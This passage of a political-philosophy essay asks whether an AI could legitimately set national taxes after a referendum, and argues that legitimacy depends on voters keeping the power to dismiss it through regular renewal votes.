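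Hidalgo's bots would at least differ from one another. If many people asked a single AI how to vote, it could decide close elections even though every ballot was still free and secret. Suppose 10 voters in 100 always follow the AI's suggestion, and the other 90 split 49 to 41. The AI's suggestion then decides who wins. Newspapers and churches have long had this sort of influence, and voters are free to listen to whomever they like. But a party that loses this way will want to know who trained the AI, just as it would want to know who owned an influential newspaper.

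Suppose 60% of voters in a referendum choose to let an AI set all national taxes, and 40% vote against it. The 60% have arguably consented, but the 40% have refused. If the 40% must pay the AI's taxes anyway, it is because they have a duty to accept the result of a fair vote. The AI's office would then get its authority from the electorate, much as it would if parliament had created the office.

A vote to put an AI in charge can justify its authority even if reasonable people doubt its judgment. As long as the electorate can dismiss the AI, those people may have to pay its taxes for the same reason they have to pay a tariff they voted against. Once the electorate can no longer dismiss it, that justification weakens every year, and the AI's defenders have to rely on the claim that it judges best, which reasonable people may dispute.

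In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill denied that people are free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that is supposed to justify it. A vote to give up the power to dismiss an AI government permanently has the same flaw. It would also take that power away from people who voted against it and from later generations.

One answer is that constitutions often bind later generations. Few people object when a constitution makes it hard for a majority to abolish free speech. But that kind of rule helps later voters keep arguing and deciding, while an entrenched AI would decide for them, including on questions the original voters never imagined. If dismissing the AI took a two-thirds majority, it could keep governing with the support of 35% of voters. Fifty years after the referendum, nobody under 68 would have been old enough to vote in it.

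Landa and Pevnick give another reason for regular votes. They are wary of referendums on policy, because each voter has little incentive to study the question and the side with more money can tailor its messages. They trust voters more to decide whether to keep someone in office after living with the results. Voters in a first referendum on an AI would have only promises to judge, but a vote four years later on whether to keep it would be closer to an ordinary election, especially if its mandate lapsed unless a majority renewed it.

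They also warn that a time limit alone doesn't make an arrangement fair. If a country gave everyone an intelligence test every four years and let only the top tenth vote, the rulers would change regularly, but excluding everyone else would still be objectionable. An AI with a four-year mandate avoids this problem if every citizen has an equal vote on renewing it. It would still need to pass the other tests, because the right to dismiss an AI is of little use if people no longer know how to govern without one.

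Such a referendum might have some chance of passing. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Lechterman reports that support was above 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. The survey came out before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable AI, and opinions may have moved a long way in either direction since. People who want to replace some politicians with AI may also not want it to have the last word, and may just be fed up with the politicians.

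Even 75% support wouldn't meet the acceptability requirement, which depends on whether reasonable people could object, not how many do. Popularity might make firms more willing to pay the taxes the AI sets. But a steelworks owner who voted against the AI can reasonably ask for a better reason to obey it than its popularity with her competitors.
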